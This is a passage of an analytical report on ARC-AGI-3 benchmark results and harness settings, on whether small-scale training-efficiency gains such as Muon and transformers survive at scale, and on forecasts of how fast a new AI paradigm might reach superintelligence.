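| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

The early scores of 0.5% show that the models were mostly failing the introductory level or using far too many moves on it. If each game had six levels, a model that finished only the first level of every game, at the human pace, would have scored nearly 5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, the successor to the model that scored best at launch.

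A new prompt introduced during the spring made it clearer that models could write notes for their next turn, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, so some of the small rise to 1.5% may come from the prompt.

The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* list, which omits the harness. GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% matches the Provider Adapter result, so other scores in the high nineties may come from similar setups. At least three developers now have models above 97%.

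Models with similar scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles differed widely on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and Opus 5 scored 90.4%, but Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 was nearly four times GPT-5.6's. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Working out a rule from given examples seems to be a different skill from finding the evidence oneself, or at least an easier one.

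### What the model is allowed to remember

The two results for Astra come from the same model playing the same games, but with different amounts of its reasoning kept between moves.

Frontier models usually reason privately before they reply. The official harness kept the model's past moves and short replies but discarded its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI found that this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the game again each time. A person in the same position would see which keys they had pressed but not remember why.

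The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit leaves room for about 40 frames. On a level that takes 50 moves, the first frames would be dropped before the model finished.

OpenAI changed both settings by retaining the private reasoning and using compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

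The fair comparison for the 38.3% is the model's 13.3% on the same games, a threefold rise. The 38.3% often appears beside the model's official 7.8%, which would make the improvement almost fivefold, but the 7.8% comes from the harder semi-private games. Opus 5 also scored its 30.2% on the semi-private games, so OpenAI's result doesn't support the claim in The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

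According to The Decoder, Chollet said that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if the settings and costs were clear. ARC Prize now reports results from both a Standard harness and a Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only "model-selected notes", while the Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's reasoning and compact long conversations.

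ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at each setting for how much the model reasons. The costs below are its totals divided by the 55 games, to the nearest dollar:

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost per game, Standard | Cost per game, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $679 | $330 |
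| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score. Even at the lowest setting, Astra scored over 30 points above its best score with the Standard harness. More reasoning usually lowered the cost, perhaps because the model wasted fewer moves.

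ARC Prize used a bare harness because it didn't want to measure how much human ingenuity had gone into a harness. Its tests before the launch support that choice. It paid researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried those harnesses on the other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, so the harness helped with only some kinds of game.

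That argument is weaker against retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products, and neither contains any advice about games. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking. So the 99.9% better shows what Astra can do with a new game, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other developers' models. ARC Prize still thinks a future system with general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness too.

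### Fewer moves than people

With the Provider Adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. Each level's score is capped at 115%, so an advantage of this size adds almost nothing to RHAE.

Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, and that an AI system able to solve a game might still need much more exploration than a person. It now says this is true only of brute-force methods. Frontier models' results are nearly all-or-nothing, and once a model has inferred how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

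Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It turned each screen into a compact list of objects, positions and rules, written in its own shorthand. One note recorded the turn number and the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. Another listed which coloured mechanisms to lengthen or shorten, and in what order. Astra could then plan a whole sequence of moves in its notes before making any of them.

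When ARC Prize gave Astra a harness that also let it run programs, it wrote software for each game. For tu93, it first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then added others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so this run isn't comparable with theirs. But it does show how the extra computation can be used, since a program that simulates the game can try thousands of moves without adding to the action count.

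The comparison with people probably overstates Astra's relative efficiency. ARC Prize paid its testers for each game they solved within a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to hurry but little reason to save moves. For a person, pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working it out first. Some testers replayed levels to improve their efficiency, but others might have used far fewer moves if somebody had paid them to. The models weren't told how ARC Prize would score them either, but by default they reason at length before moves.

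Regardless of this objection, the original prediction was wrong. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need substantially more moves than people, under the same conditions and with the same pay for the testers, but Astra needed about half as many.

### What a game costs

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. With the Standard harness, its best run cost about $475 a game.

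ARC Prize compares this with what it paid people. They received $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt before bonuses, so Astra was about 27 times as expensive. But people solved 42% of games in the public set. If they solve the hidden games at the same rate, each solved game costs about $35 including the $5 bonus, and Astra costs about ten times as much per solved game. The ratio is somewhat lower if people fail more often on the hidden games.

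Most of a tester's pay is for time and willingness, not for the brain's running costs. ARC Prize therefore also priced the energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, which over 90 minutes comes to

$$0.020\ \text{kW} \times 1.5\ \text{h} \times \$0.20\ \text{per kWh} = \$0.006$$

or 0.067 cents a game. Astra's $342 is about 500,000 times as much. This comparison is unfair in the other direction, because OpenAI's price has to cover chips, buildings, staff and profit as well as electricity.

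A rough comparison of computation falls between the two. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in ten minutes, the average time per game in a session. At $2.50 an hour, $342 would rent an H100 chip for 137 hours, enough for about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP at its rated speed, or some 800 times as much as the brain. The real ratio could be much lower, because chips rarely reach their rated speed, the price includes profit, and Carlsmith's range for the brain is very wide. But the costs don't suggest that Astra plays with as little computation as a person, even excluding its training.

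### Why a data-hungry model could pass

As far as outsiders know, Astra is a product of the current paradigm. Its score is therefore evidence that a system can use new experience very efficiently after extremely wasteful training, not that anyone has found a different kind of learner.

Suppose a player considers 1,000 equally likely rules that a new game might follow, and each well-chosen move eliminates half of those remaining. Finding the right rule takes about ten moves, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A player whose earlier experience had already narrowed the list to eight would need only three. Both players learn equally well from each move, so the difference comes entirely from the second player's better prior.

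ARC Prize tried to equalize priors by requiring only core knowledge that everyone has. That excludes facts and symbols, but it can't exclude general experience of how games usually work or how to investigate an unfamiliar system. A model trained on trillions of tokens and then with a great deal of reinforcement learning may have more of this experience than any human tester, so the test can't distinguish a better way of learning from greater prior experience.

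Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The paper warns that someone could generate large numbers of lookalike games to train on, and ARC Prize suspects that something similar happened with its older puzzles. Outsiders can't rule this out for Astra. But the hidden games were designed to differ from the public ones, so to help, such training would have had to teach something fairly general about exploring new games.

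In April the paper made the stronger claim that reasoning models succeed only where they know enough about a field and a program can check their answers exactly, whereas human reasoning has no such limits. ARC-AGI-3's unknown goals and unfamiliar rules were supposed to expose the models' limits. Either the claim was too strong, or the relevant knowledge is broader than ARC Prize thought and includes how to investigate almost any small, rule-governed world.

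The games are still much simpler than most of what people learn. Their rules are fixed, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence. It had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence.

### The contest and a possible successor

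ARC Prize's contest on these games bars commercial models, so it is a better place to look for unusual methods. A small image network from Tufa Labs won a trial contest in the summer of 2025. It used reinforcement learning to predict which moves would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up built a map of the states it had visited and scored 6.71%. Both explored as many moves as they could in search of a winning combination, an approach that RHAE is meant to penalise.

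By June 2026, the leading open entries had moved to the current paradigm of pretrained language models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won again, this time with Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The model plays by writing and running short Python programs. Tufa Labs found that its hand-designed tools made the results worse, and credits most of its gains to better base models and to showing the model pictures of the board. The next two entries used Google's Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model.

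Outside the contest, entrants report their own scores on the public games, and ARC Prize doesn't normally verify these scores. In late July, one entrant reported that a system called Tycho had scored 100% at a cost of $2,986, or about $119 a game. Tycho pairs a language model with a second component that can write a working simulation of the game and test it against what has happened so far.

The main contest prize is $700,000 for a score of 100% on the private games. If nobody wins, the prize carries over to the next annual contest, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. The final results don't seem to be out yet. A win under the contest's hardware limits would be better evidence of compute efficiency than Astra's score is, although it still wouldn't account for the compute used to pretrain any open model.

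ARC Prize doesn't seem to have announced a successor either. In March, according to TBPN Digest, its co-founder Mike Knoop described plans for a new version every year up to the fifth. Since Astra's result, ARC Prize has been considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves, neither of which is mainly about how few moves a player needs.

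## Whether gains at small scale survive at large scale

Slowrun entries train on 100 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the tens of trillions that frontier models train on. A win at that size is an early signal only if the advantage lasts as the training text grows. Some past advantages grew much larger with scale, while others stayed about the same or shrank, and a test at one size can't show which will happen.

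### Constant and growing advantages

Suppose a contest compares two new recipes on 100 million tokens. Recipe A has a data-efficiency multiplier of 10 at every scale. Recipe B's multiplier is 2 at 100 million tokens and doubles with each tenfold increase in data, reaching 8 at 10 billion.

| Tokens the recipe trains on | Multiplier of A | Multiplier of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 | 2 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 4 |
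| 10 billion | 10 | 8 |
| 100 billion | 10 | 16 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 32 |

A wins the contest easily. But if B's trend holds, B overtakes A at about 21 billion tokens, and at 1 trillion tokens it needs less than a third of the data A would need to reach the same loss.

In a scaling law, limited data adds a term $c/D^{\beta}$ to the loss. Recipe A acts as if it had ten times the data, which reduces $c$ without changing the exponent $\beta$. Recipe B's multiplier is $2\,(D/10^8)^{0.30}$, so its data term shrinks as $D^{-1.3\beta}$. If the standard recipe's exponent is 0.28, B's is about 0.36. Kim and colleagues' recipes have nearly equal exponents, so their advantage seems to be like A's.

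A multiplier can also grow because the standard recipe scales badly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only a few specialised sub-networks, need half as much compute as ordinary transformers at any scale. But their advantage over the older networks that transformers replaced grows with model size, so by that comparison they seem to improve every year as developers train larger models, even if nobody invents anything.

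### LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains they measured in small experiments account for little of the estimated 22,000-fold rise in training efficiency. They then examined whether gains that grow with scale could account for the rest.

The researchers first changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as its normalisation or position encoding, and measured how much compute it then needed to reach a fixed loss. No single change reduced the compute by as much as a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from switching to a transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but a model with all the changes achieved only a 7.9-fold reduction. Combining the separate gains of several contest entries could overestimate their total effect in the same way.

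Next they compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling until about 2017. An LSTM carries a running summary forward from token to token. They trained both types on web text, in sizes from 1.6 million to between 20 and 30 million parameters, and tuned the learning rates in the same way. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, they fitted the loss to training compute $C$:

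$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + \frac{86.2}{C^{0.093}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + \frac{39.7}{C^{0.067}}$$

At equal loss, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as $C^{\,1-0.067/0.093}$, or about $C^{0.28}$, where $C$ is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in $C$ therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by 1.9, similar to recipe B's doubling.

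These compute savings imply data-efficiency multipliers of roughly the square root of the compute ratio. All the models in the scaling runs had a budget of 40 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of the data.

| Point of comparison | Compute ratio | Implied data-efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3, which the transformer reaches on about 80 million tokens | 7.9 | 2.8 |
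| Loss of 4.4, which it reaches on about 460 million tokens | 29 | 5.4 |
| Training runs of 2017, extrapolated | 77 | 8.8 |
| Training runs of 2023, extrapolated | 352 | 19 |

(The last row uses an older style of transformer, so it slightly understates the modern one.)

By contrast, removing four refinements made since 2017 barely changed how the transformer scaled, lowering its exponent from 0.093 to 0.089. Those refinements behave almost like recipe A, although in these fits their advantage still grows by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute.

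The second growing advantage came from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 rule by Kaplan and colleagues put most extra compute into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla rule increases model size and data in equal proportion.

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate the total gain for a notable 2023 model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Because the gains multiply, the researchers give each gain's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

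| Change | Gain in compute efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller refinements | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The first two rows depend on scale and together make up 88% of the gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

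### Why a small benchmark could have missed the transformer

The dataset size in the first row of the LSTM table is close to BabyLM's Strict limit of 100 million words. At that size, the transformer's implied multiplier is only 2.8, even including years of later refinements. Slowrun's opening entry, a single heavily regularised model, had a multiplier of 3.9. The comparison is loose because Slowrun's entrants can use far more compute per token, but a data-efficiency contest of this size might well have ranked careful regularisation above the transformer.

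Tuning could have hidden the difference too. One of the small LSTMs reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout settings recommended in earlier research, and 5.9 with no dropout. On the fitted curves, the gap between an LSTM and a transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP is only about 0.45, so a similar mistake in the transformer's settings would have put it behind. The curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM should have the lower loss, although that is far outside the range of the fit.

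The Chinchilla rule would have been even harder to spot at small scale. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, it saves between 1% and about 20% of the compute for training runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. BabyLM's 2025 baseline took 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, near the bottom of that compute range.

Some methods may also make small models worse and large ones better. Epoch AI gives reasoning training as a plausible example, since it would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2 but became very important for much larger models. The reverse is also common. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

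### How reliable the estimates are

The fits for small models are tight, but the large estimated gains depend on extrapolating far beyond the data. Epoch AI criticised the first version of the study for using LSTM runs of under 10¹⁷ FLOP to infer gains at 10²³. The revised version extrapolates only to about 10²², which still leaves four or five orders of magnitude without data.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. A less careful way of varying the gap gave a range from 17 to over 2 million. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain, so the finding that most of the progress depended on scale is much firmer than the estimated total gain of 3,360. The finding also held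 across the revision. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* gave the scale-dependent share as 91% in the first version, for a larger training run.

The LSTM might also have done better with different settings, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs. In these experiments, the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use 128, which may have disadvantaged the LSTM. The researchers acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change how it scales. An earlier outside estimate, based on published models, gives their numbers some support. It put the gain from switching to transformers at 60-fold, not far from their 77-fold for 2017.

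Byrnes raised a different objection in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The first version explained nearly all of the 22,000-fold rise without counting the methods that let models handle long texts, so he concluded that something in it must be slightly wrong. The revised total falls short of the rise by a factor of 6.5, which those methods and better data could explain.

Better data may matter more than better model recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years and scored the results on multiple-choice tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. They suspect that model improvements would matter more in larger runs, because small models have little capacity and suffer more from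 bad text.

The benefit of careful data selection may shrink as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper claiming that with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. This could apply to BabyLM, where entrants may choose their own text, and a selection that helps a small model might do nothing for a large one.

Forethought also thinks the study understates the role of scale. The study assumed a constant 2-times gain from a mixture of experts, but two other papers report a gain that grows with compute. One estimates it at 7 times for 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20 times for 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are very inconsistent, so they are better evidence that the gain grows with compute than of its size.

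### Muon: from a small contest to trillion-parameter models

Small contests can also produce methods that large developers adopt. The best example is Muon, an optimiser (a procedure for adjusting a model's weights) that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun in 2024. Contestants in the speedrun train a 124-million-parameter model on eight H100 chips.

The usual optimiser, AdamW, scales the adjustment to each weight separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Any matrix of adjustments $G$ can be split into a set of directions and the strength of the push in each one:

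$$G = U\Sigma V^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; UV^{\top}$$

The strengths are in $\Sigma$, and Muon removes them. If the batch would push a layer with strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon makes both pushes about equally strong, so the model also learns from the weaker pattern. Muon approximates this with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which takes much less compute than calculating the split exactly. AdamW still handles the model's input and output layers.

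Muon needed changes before it worked in large models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Liu and colleagues added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates, then used the modified optimizer to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI used a variant for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other models pretrained with Muon.

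Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, was trained with Muon, so the optimiser works at that size. The training run doesn't show how much compute Muon saved, because developers don't normally train such a large model twice to compare optimisers. Measurements of the savings come from much smaller models, and the results are inconsistent.

### Retesting optimisers across scales

The original claim for the Muon optimiser was that it needs about half as much training as AdamW. The paper *Muon* (2025) supports this. In its experiments, the optimiser reached any given loss with 48 to 52% of AdamW's FLOP, and the saving grew slightly with model size.

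Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many such comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. They showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could make training nearly twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for most of the new optimisers.

They therefore tuned AdamW and ten alternatives equally thoroughly. For each optimiser, they varied one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of data, then used the results to predict good settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. They measured speed as a data-efficiency multiplier relative to AdamW.

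None of the alternatives had a multiplier above 1.4. The multipliers for Muon and Soap, two optimisers that work on whole matrices, fell from about 1.4 in the smallest models to 1.1 in the largest, so about three quarters of the gain disappeared. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but no longer scored better on benchmarks, averaging 66.98 compared with 67.15 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

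Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. They derived rules for how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a model gets wider and deeper. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed at about 1.4, but with the standard settings their advantage quickly vanished.

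| Test of Muon against AdamW | Model sizes | Gain in the smallest model | Gain in the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, as Qiu and colleagues report it | 400 million to 1.5 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Poor settings for the larger models could explain the middle row. Wen and colleagues ran a full search to check their predicted AdamW settings at 1.2 billion parameters, but they don't describe one for Muon. Developers have also adopted Muon for far larger models, which counts against Wen and colleagues' forecast for 7 billion parameters, though developers may have other reasons to use it. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that Muon keeps its advantage when each batch of text is very large, which lets a developer spread training over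 more chips.

The disagreement is about very small differences in loss. Qiu and colleagues point out that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in the estimated compute. At that rate, multipliers of 1.4 and 1.1 differ by only about 1.2% in loss.

The trend also depends on whether the model or the training data grows. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, the multipliers of the matrix-based optimisers fell as models got larger but rose as a model of fixed size trained on more text. Muon was best with moderate amounts of text, but Soap overtook it with large amounts. An experiment that scaled only the model or only the data would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the effect of scaling the other.

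Other optimisers have kept less of their small-scale advantage. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), methods that use only the direction of each adjustment could beat AdamW in small models with large batches, but they lost this advantage at 720 million parameters. Soap's lead shrank too. Two refinements of AdamW, MARS and AdEMAMix, stayed well ahead of AdamW and beat Muon. Wen and colleagues found the opposite order, which they attributed mostly to their larger batches and more thorough tuning.

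An optimiser that needs less data may not need less training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small language and image models. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal training time, AdamW did better on the language models, because Muon's own calculations took up over half of the training time. According to Wen and colleagues, better software can cut that overhead to under 10%, so the equal-time result applies mainly to the basic version of Muon's code.

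### What a benchmark would have to publish

To tell recipe A from recipe B, a benchmark would have to publish the multiplier at several data sizes, such as 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. How the multiplier changes with data size is more informative than its value at any one size. A new kind of learner could start below a well-tuned transformer and still be the more important discovery if its multiplier doubled with each tenfold increase in data.

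The standard recipe needs as much tuning as the new one at every size. Otherwise the curve may only show where the organisers stopped adjusting the learning rate. Entrants should also report losses from finished training runs, since Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can flip late in training. Each point on the curve should be reported with its training compute, because a rising multiplier might only reflect rising compute.

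The BabyLM contest already has tracks of 10 million and 100 million words, so its organisers could ask entrants to run the same recipe in both and compare the results with a standard model trained on various amounts of text. Slowrun, another contest, already has a curve showing how its standard models perform with different amounts of text, but it tests entries at only one size. Kim and colleagues tested four sizes, though the largest was only eight times the smallest.

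Measuring a scaling curve needn't take much compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017. A curve would be much harder to produce for Slowrun's largest ensembles, which already take over 2,000 H100-hours on 100 million tokens. Entries in the one-hour track would be easier to repeat on more data.

Even a good curve supports only a limited forecast. Suppose a benchmark measured recipe B up to 10 billion tokens, but its estimate of the multiplier's growth rate could be wrong by 25% either way. At 1 trillion tokens, the multiplier would be between 23 and 45, enough to prefer B to A. At 40 trillion tokens, about the size of a frontier training set, it would be between 52 and 181.

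## Which results would signal a new paradigm, and how early

Measuring how a training recipe's advantage changes with scale takes weeks or months, and confirming the result takes longer. These measurements would give early warning only if a new kind of AI were noticeable for longer than they take to make and confirm before it surpassed people. Estimates of that period range from no time to several years.

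### How much warning to expect

In *Foom and doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a brain-like paradigm will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. By "impressive" he means that it does useful intellectual work that language models can't. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a scenario in which language models automate AI research, which puts the same step at millions of person-years. He expects the step to take at most two years of calendar time, and he wouldn't rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week.

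Byrnes expects a fast climb to superintelligence mainly because a brain-like learner would have to build up its own understanding, as AlphaZero did with board games, whereas language models became useful quickly by imitating what people have written. He argues that anything that could stop such a learner from becoming superintelligent would therefore already have stopped it from becoming useful. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it. Byrnes adds that anyone who predicts a slow climb has to name an obstacle that allows impressive work but remains after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

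Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the most detailed reply in the comments and names compute efficiency as an obstacle. He says early versions might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, and reducing that would take a while. Developers would run these versions on the huge clusters they already own, so he expects a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine an early version with a language model or train it on human text, which would make progress more gradual.

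He also doubts that a simple core idea means quick development. He says a 30-page guide could explain how modern language models work, but they still took many years to develop. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes answers that language models have gone through a long series of improvements because they depend on data and compute, and that brain-like AI wouldn't follow this pattern.

The two also disagree about what chess and Go show. Greenblatt points out that programs took many years to pass through the human range in both games. He estimates that AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations of human ability with each tenfold increase in compute. Going from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would then take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around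 the level of top humans. If that rate held throughout, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute.

In Byrnes's version of the analogy, language models correspond to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. On this reading, the slow years are happening now, before the new paradigm arrives. Greenblatt replied that in this version language models would still automate much of human work first, and the new paradigm would then need a year or two and vast computing resources, far more than one graphics card, to beat the best people. Both consider the analogy imperfect.

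Byrnes doesn't think mixing in imitation would help. He imagines giving a clever person, Alice, a module that makes her repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation, and thinks it would hinder her understanding. If he's right, a hybrid would be no better than a language model, and his claim wouldn't apply to it, because the claim covers only systems that do things language models can't. This makes the claim harder to test, since a hybrid that improved slowly could always be counted as another language model.

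Another commenter argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps at once, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many separately useful parts, perhaps 20. A team that had found half of them might have human-level AI that was extremely expensive, or no more capable than an unskilled worker, and still have years of work left. Somebody else objected that although engineers developed the modern steam engine from cruder engines that ran, a person who copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in.

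Greenblatt's view has more evidence. The transformer, for instance, needed years of scaling before its advantage over LSTMs became enormous. But this evidence comes from approaches to AI that Byrnes thinks are wrong, so it can't rule out his scenario.

Efficiency tests might give earlier notice than his two years suggest. He counts those years from when a system does something that language models can't, whereas a system can win a contest like BabyLM by beating other small models trained on the same text. However, he includes using language among the abilities a brain-like system would need to reach that threshold. If it learned language late, BabyLM and Slowrun would miss it, and tests based on video or games would be more useful. He also warns that a system that never stops learning is hard to assess, because it could fail a test and work out the answer later.

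### When a new paradigm might arrive

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that needing a new paradigm wouldn't put human-level AI far in the future. He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for $a$ years will probably last about $a$ more. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{new paradigm within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{t+a}$$

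Transformers appeared nine years earlier, so the chance of an equally big advance is 50% within nine years and 25% within three. Modern deep learning dates from 2010, 16 years earlier, so the chance of an advance on that scale is 25% within about five years. He thinks progress will be faster than this because the number of AI researchers has grown so much.

The rule's results depend heavily on the choice of landmark. Alexander's list has 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, and modern deep learning, but only two between chatbots and models that reason before they answer. His percentages therefore show little more than that an early arrival is plausible, which fits Byrnes's guess of "probably 5 to 25 years".

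Alexander also gives a reason to expect short notice that doesn't depend on how the brain works. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because developers had to scale up. Now that they have, they could quickly give a new method enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

But he doesn't expect a sudden jump. In his view, labs won't risk switching while language models still improve with scale, so a new paradigm will start roughly where language models stop and improve at the same rate. That doesn't follow if the new paradigm is much more efficient. A method that needs 1,000 times less compute should improve much faster than language models did if it runs on the clusters built for them.

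### Six criteria

There doesn't seem to be an agreed standard for recognising a new paradigm from test results. The criteria proposed below are based on the ways earlier results have looked more important than they were.

1. The learner needs less data and less computation than a standard model with the same score. Otherwise its makers may have traded one for the other, as Slowrun's record-holders did.

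2. The advantage grows with scale. This excludes tuning tricks that help small models and then fade. Gundlach and colleagues traced most past progress to changes whose benefit grew. An advantage of 1,000 would be important even if it stayed constant, so growth matters most when the initial advantage is modest, as the transformer's was.

3. One program, with the same settings, succeeds in several unrelated domains. This excludes networks designed around a single kind of task, such as the small ARC transformers with built-in information about grids. Byrnes's comparison is a person learning to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot, who gets rapidly better within a few hours without any change to the brain's design. An AI system fails this criterion if its developers have to build a simulated restaurant before it can learn to manage a real one.

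4. The accounts include everything the learner inherited, such as teacher models, synthetic text, pretrained parts and automated searches for a good design. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities while using 3% of its training compute. That looks like a 33-fold saving, but DistilBERT learned from BERT, so the two together took 103%. FLOP can't measure the priors that designers build in by hand, so the team should list these and report the score without each one.

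5. Outsiders reproduce the result on hidden tests. This excludes scores that come from tuning a system to public tests. Outsiders should also train the system again from scratch, because a high score on a hidden test doesn't show what data or computation went into it.

6. The gain is much larger than ordinary progress would deliver anyway. This excludes an impressive comparison with a model that is simply out of date.

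### How fast ordinary methods improve

Until recently, several estimates put the fall in compute needed to reach a given level of performance at about three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three. Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025. *Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated threefold from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

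In December 2025 Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He used models released between 2023 and 2025 and worked in four steps:

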